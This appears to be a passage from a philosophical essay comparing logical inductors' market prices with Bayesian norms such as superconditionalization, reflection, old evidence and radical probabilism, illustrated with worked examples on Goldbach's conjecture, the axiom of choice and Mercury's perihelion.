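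Pettigrew puts no logical limits on what an agent may have failed to rule out, whereas every world that remains for a logical inductor obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" from the first day. Even a tautology a million symbols long is therefore true in all of the inductor's remaining worlds, as it was for Garber's agents. But the inductor may still give that tautology a low price, because the remaining worlds limit the traders' budgets and don't directly limit the prices.

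If we use the remaining worlds, superconditionalization can fail at the first step, because there may be no single weighting that fits even the old prices. B is true in every remaining world where "A and B" is true, so no weighting gives "A and B" a price of 0.12 and B a price of 0.01.

We could instead count every assignment of truth values as a possible world for the inductor, including those that break the rules for "and". We could then treat all the sentences as independent, so any set of prices would be a weighted average of truth values. The norm for credences at a single time would therefore be empty, as Dogramaci suspected all such norms are.

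Huttegger's condition for a single change is that no world goes from zero weight to positive weight. With so many worlds, this is also easy to meet. For any finite set of sentences, we can choose weights that meet the condition if and only if every sentence priced at 0 stays at 0 and every sentence priced at 1 stays at 1. The jump from 0.10 to 0.55 in the two-trader market therefore meets it, and so would a jump from 0.10 to 0.90 for no reason.

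Some price changes in a logical inductor fail even this test. The algorithm gives price 0 to any sentence that no trader has yet considered, and if the sentence is a theorem, its price must later rise towards 1. No form of conditionalization can raise a credence of 0. Prices can also fall from 1. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an inductor that is briefly certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four and later corrects itself, which an agent who had become certain of this by conditionalizing could not do.

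The inductor can recover from certainty in an unproved sentence, but not from a mistaken entry on its list. Suppose a faulty proof puts S on the list and a correct proof later adds not-S. No remaining world makes both true, so from then on there are no worlds in which to value a trader's holdings. Only the finitely many earlier days count, and a trader's possible gains on each are bounded. No trader can then exploit the prices, whatever they are, so every sequence of prices meets the criterion. The framework depends on a reliable list, much as the usual arguments for conditionalization depend on the agent learning only truths.

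### What the inductor expects its later prices to be

Huttegger's condition for a plan requires the old credences to be a weighted average of the possible new ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something similar about a logical inductor's prices. Suppose an efficient program can write down a series of sentences φₙ, and for each day n there is a later day f(n). As n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the inductor's expectation, on day n, of the price of φₙ on day f(n).

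An inductor can have such expectations because its language includes sentences about its own prices. On day n it calculates the expected later price of φₙ by averaging the prices of n sentences: "the later price is above 0", "the later price is above 1/n", and so on up to (n − 1)/n. Suppose φₙ says that a remote digit of π is a 7, and the inductor is sure that its later price will be either 0 or 1. If each of the n sentences has a price of 0.10, the expected later price of φₙ is 0.10, and its current price should be about the same.

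This rules out price changes that the inductor can predict. If it keeps predicting that the prices in some series will rise by 20 cents, it will eventually raise them in advance. In the long run, it therefore avoids the mistake of the agent who planned to move from 1/2 to 3/4 whatever she discovered.

But the theorem falls short of Huttegger's condition because its equality is only approximate and may fail badly on any given day. The condition also requires one set of weights that works for every world, but the prices of sentences about later prices may be incoherent on a finite day.

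Huttegger's condition also depends on which later prices count as possible. The algorithm and the deductive process are both computer programs, so the price of φₙ on day f(n) is a mathematical fact, and only one price can really occur. If we counted only that price, the condition would require the present price to equal it already. The condition makes sense only if we also count impossible prices that the inductor has not yet ruled out by calculation.

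Averaging also puts little restriction on why a price changes, so it can allow the plan to let a coin toss decide one's credence in Goldbach's conjecture. A logical inductor could make one such jump and still satisfy the logical induction criterion, but it could not keep making them indefinitely, because its price for the conjecture has to converge.

The stricter form of the reflection principle, on which an agent defers to her later credence, fails for some sentences. Let X be the sentence "my price for X on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price will be exactly 0.5, X is false, so the price of X conditional on that later price should be near 0, rather than the 0.5 that the principle requires. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one. Conditional on its later price for a sentence being above 0.95, with borderline cases counted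 only in part, the inductor's current price for that sentence is at least about 0.95.

### Old evidence and the ur-prior

The algorithm has no stored credences to go back and repair. Each day it combines the traders' fixed starting weights with their results so far, which is a little like returning to an ur-prior and applying all the evidence again. But the weights belong to trading strategies rather than hypotheses about the world, and the algorithm never revises them in response to a new theorem.

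In the Mercury case, let H be general relativity and E the advance of Mercury's perihelion. A deductive process can list any sentences that a program can generate, so suppose that E is already on the list and "if H then E" now joins it. E is true in every remaining world, so the conditional is too, and adding it eliminates no worlds. The list affects prices only by determining which worlds remain, so every later price is exactly what it would have been without the new entry. Similarly, in the worked example, striking out "H and not-E" had no effect on an agent who already knew E.

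Listing a stronger sentence, such as the arithmetical statement that a derivation of E from H exists, could make a difference. Some remaining worlds would make this sentence false, so listing it could change the traders' budgets. Whether the price of H then rose would depend on the traders. One might have learned, for instance, that hypotheses that yield known measurements usually turn out well. This resembles Garber's solution, with the traders' strategies in place of the agent's earlier opinion of how H ⊢ E bears on H.

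Garrabrant and colleagues include the use of old evidence among the things a good reasoner should do, but call their algorithm's performance at it interesting but unclear. A trader who enters on day 1,000 earns nothing for earlier observations that its strategy would have predicted. However, an efficient trader can test many rules against the past and bet on those that fit. If successful, it would give a new theory credit for old evidence, at a rate that depended on the trader's success rather than on a repaired likelihood.

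### Which of two prices should move

Dogramaci's norm for entailments leaves open whether the student of the Banach–Tarski theorem should lower her credence of 0.7 in the axiom of choice or raise her credence of 0.05 in the doubling of the ball. A market settles this because traders with opposing views bet different amounts.

Suppose some traders think the axiom worth 70 cents, others think the doubling worth 5 cents, and a wealthy trader has learned that the axiom implies the doubling. The last of these sells the axiom and buys the doubling until their prices almost meet. If the traders on each side buy or sell equally many shares for each cent of difference from their own valuation, the prices meet at about 0.375. If the axiom's supporters trade nine times as heavily as the others, they meet at about

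(9 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.635.

The market's closest equivalent to the strength of evidence that Dogramaci appealed to is the size of the trades a trader's budget can support, which partly reflects how well the trader's earlier bets turned out. Past success is a reasonable guide for a series of similar questions. It is a weaker guide for the axiom of choice, because the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, so bets on it may never pay out. Two logical inductors could follow the same list of theorems and give the axiom different prices forever.

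### Changing one's mind without a rule known in advance

Jeffrey came to defend radical probabilism, the view that a rational person may change her credences without conditionalizing on anything. Demski explains and defends this view, using logical induction as the main example, and begins by noting that the bookmaker in the betting argument for conditionalization has to know the agent's plan. But someone who is shown a surprising proof may not know how she will respond until she has thought about it. Even if her response follows a rule, she has no faster way to find the result than to think it through.

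The credences of an agent of this kind must still converge, and she must not expect them to move in a particular direction. Demski points out that conditionalization does not always make credences converge, even for ordinary evidence. Suppose someone is sure that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, when in fact it is fair. Whenever she has seen equally many heads and tails, her credence in each hypothesis is 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. The counts will be equal infinitely often, so if she conditionalizes, she will keep changing her mind forever. A trader could profit from these swings without knowing that the coin was fair.

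In Demski's account, an inductor's prices move through the search for a balance among all the traders. Once we know the new prices, we can usually find Bayes factors that lead to them from the old ones, and describe the change as a response to evidence. This description doesn't help us calculate the new prices, because we need them to find the factors. Even a complete list of the traders' bids would not always determine the prices, because several sets of prices may balance the same trades.

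The inductor therefore has a definite procedure where Jeffrey had only conditions, but the procedure is not a rule of the form "on learning E, adopt these credences". Demski suggests that conditionalization still works as a forecast. If an agent will learn E or not-E by a certain day, her credence in H given E should equal the average credence in H that she expects to have by then if she learns E. Her actual credence could be higher or lower, because she will have had more time to think. Demski does not prove this, and thinks that it probably needs further conditions, such as a credence in E above 0.
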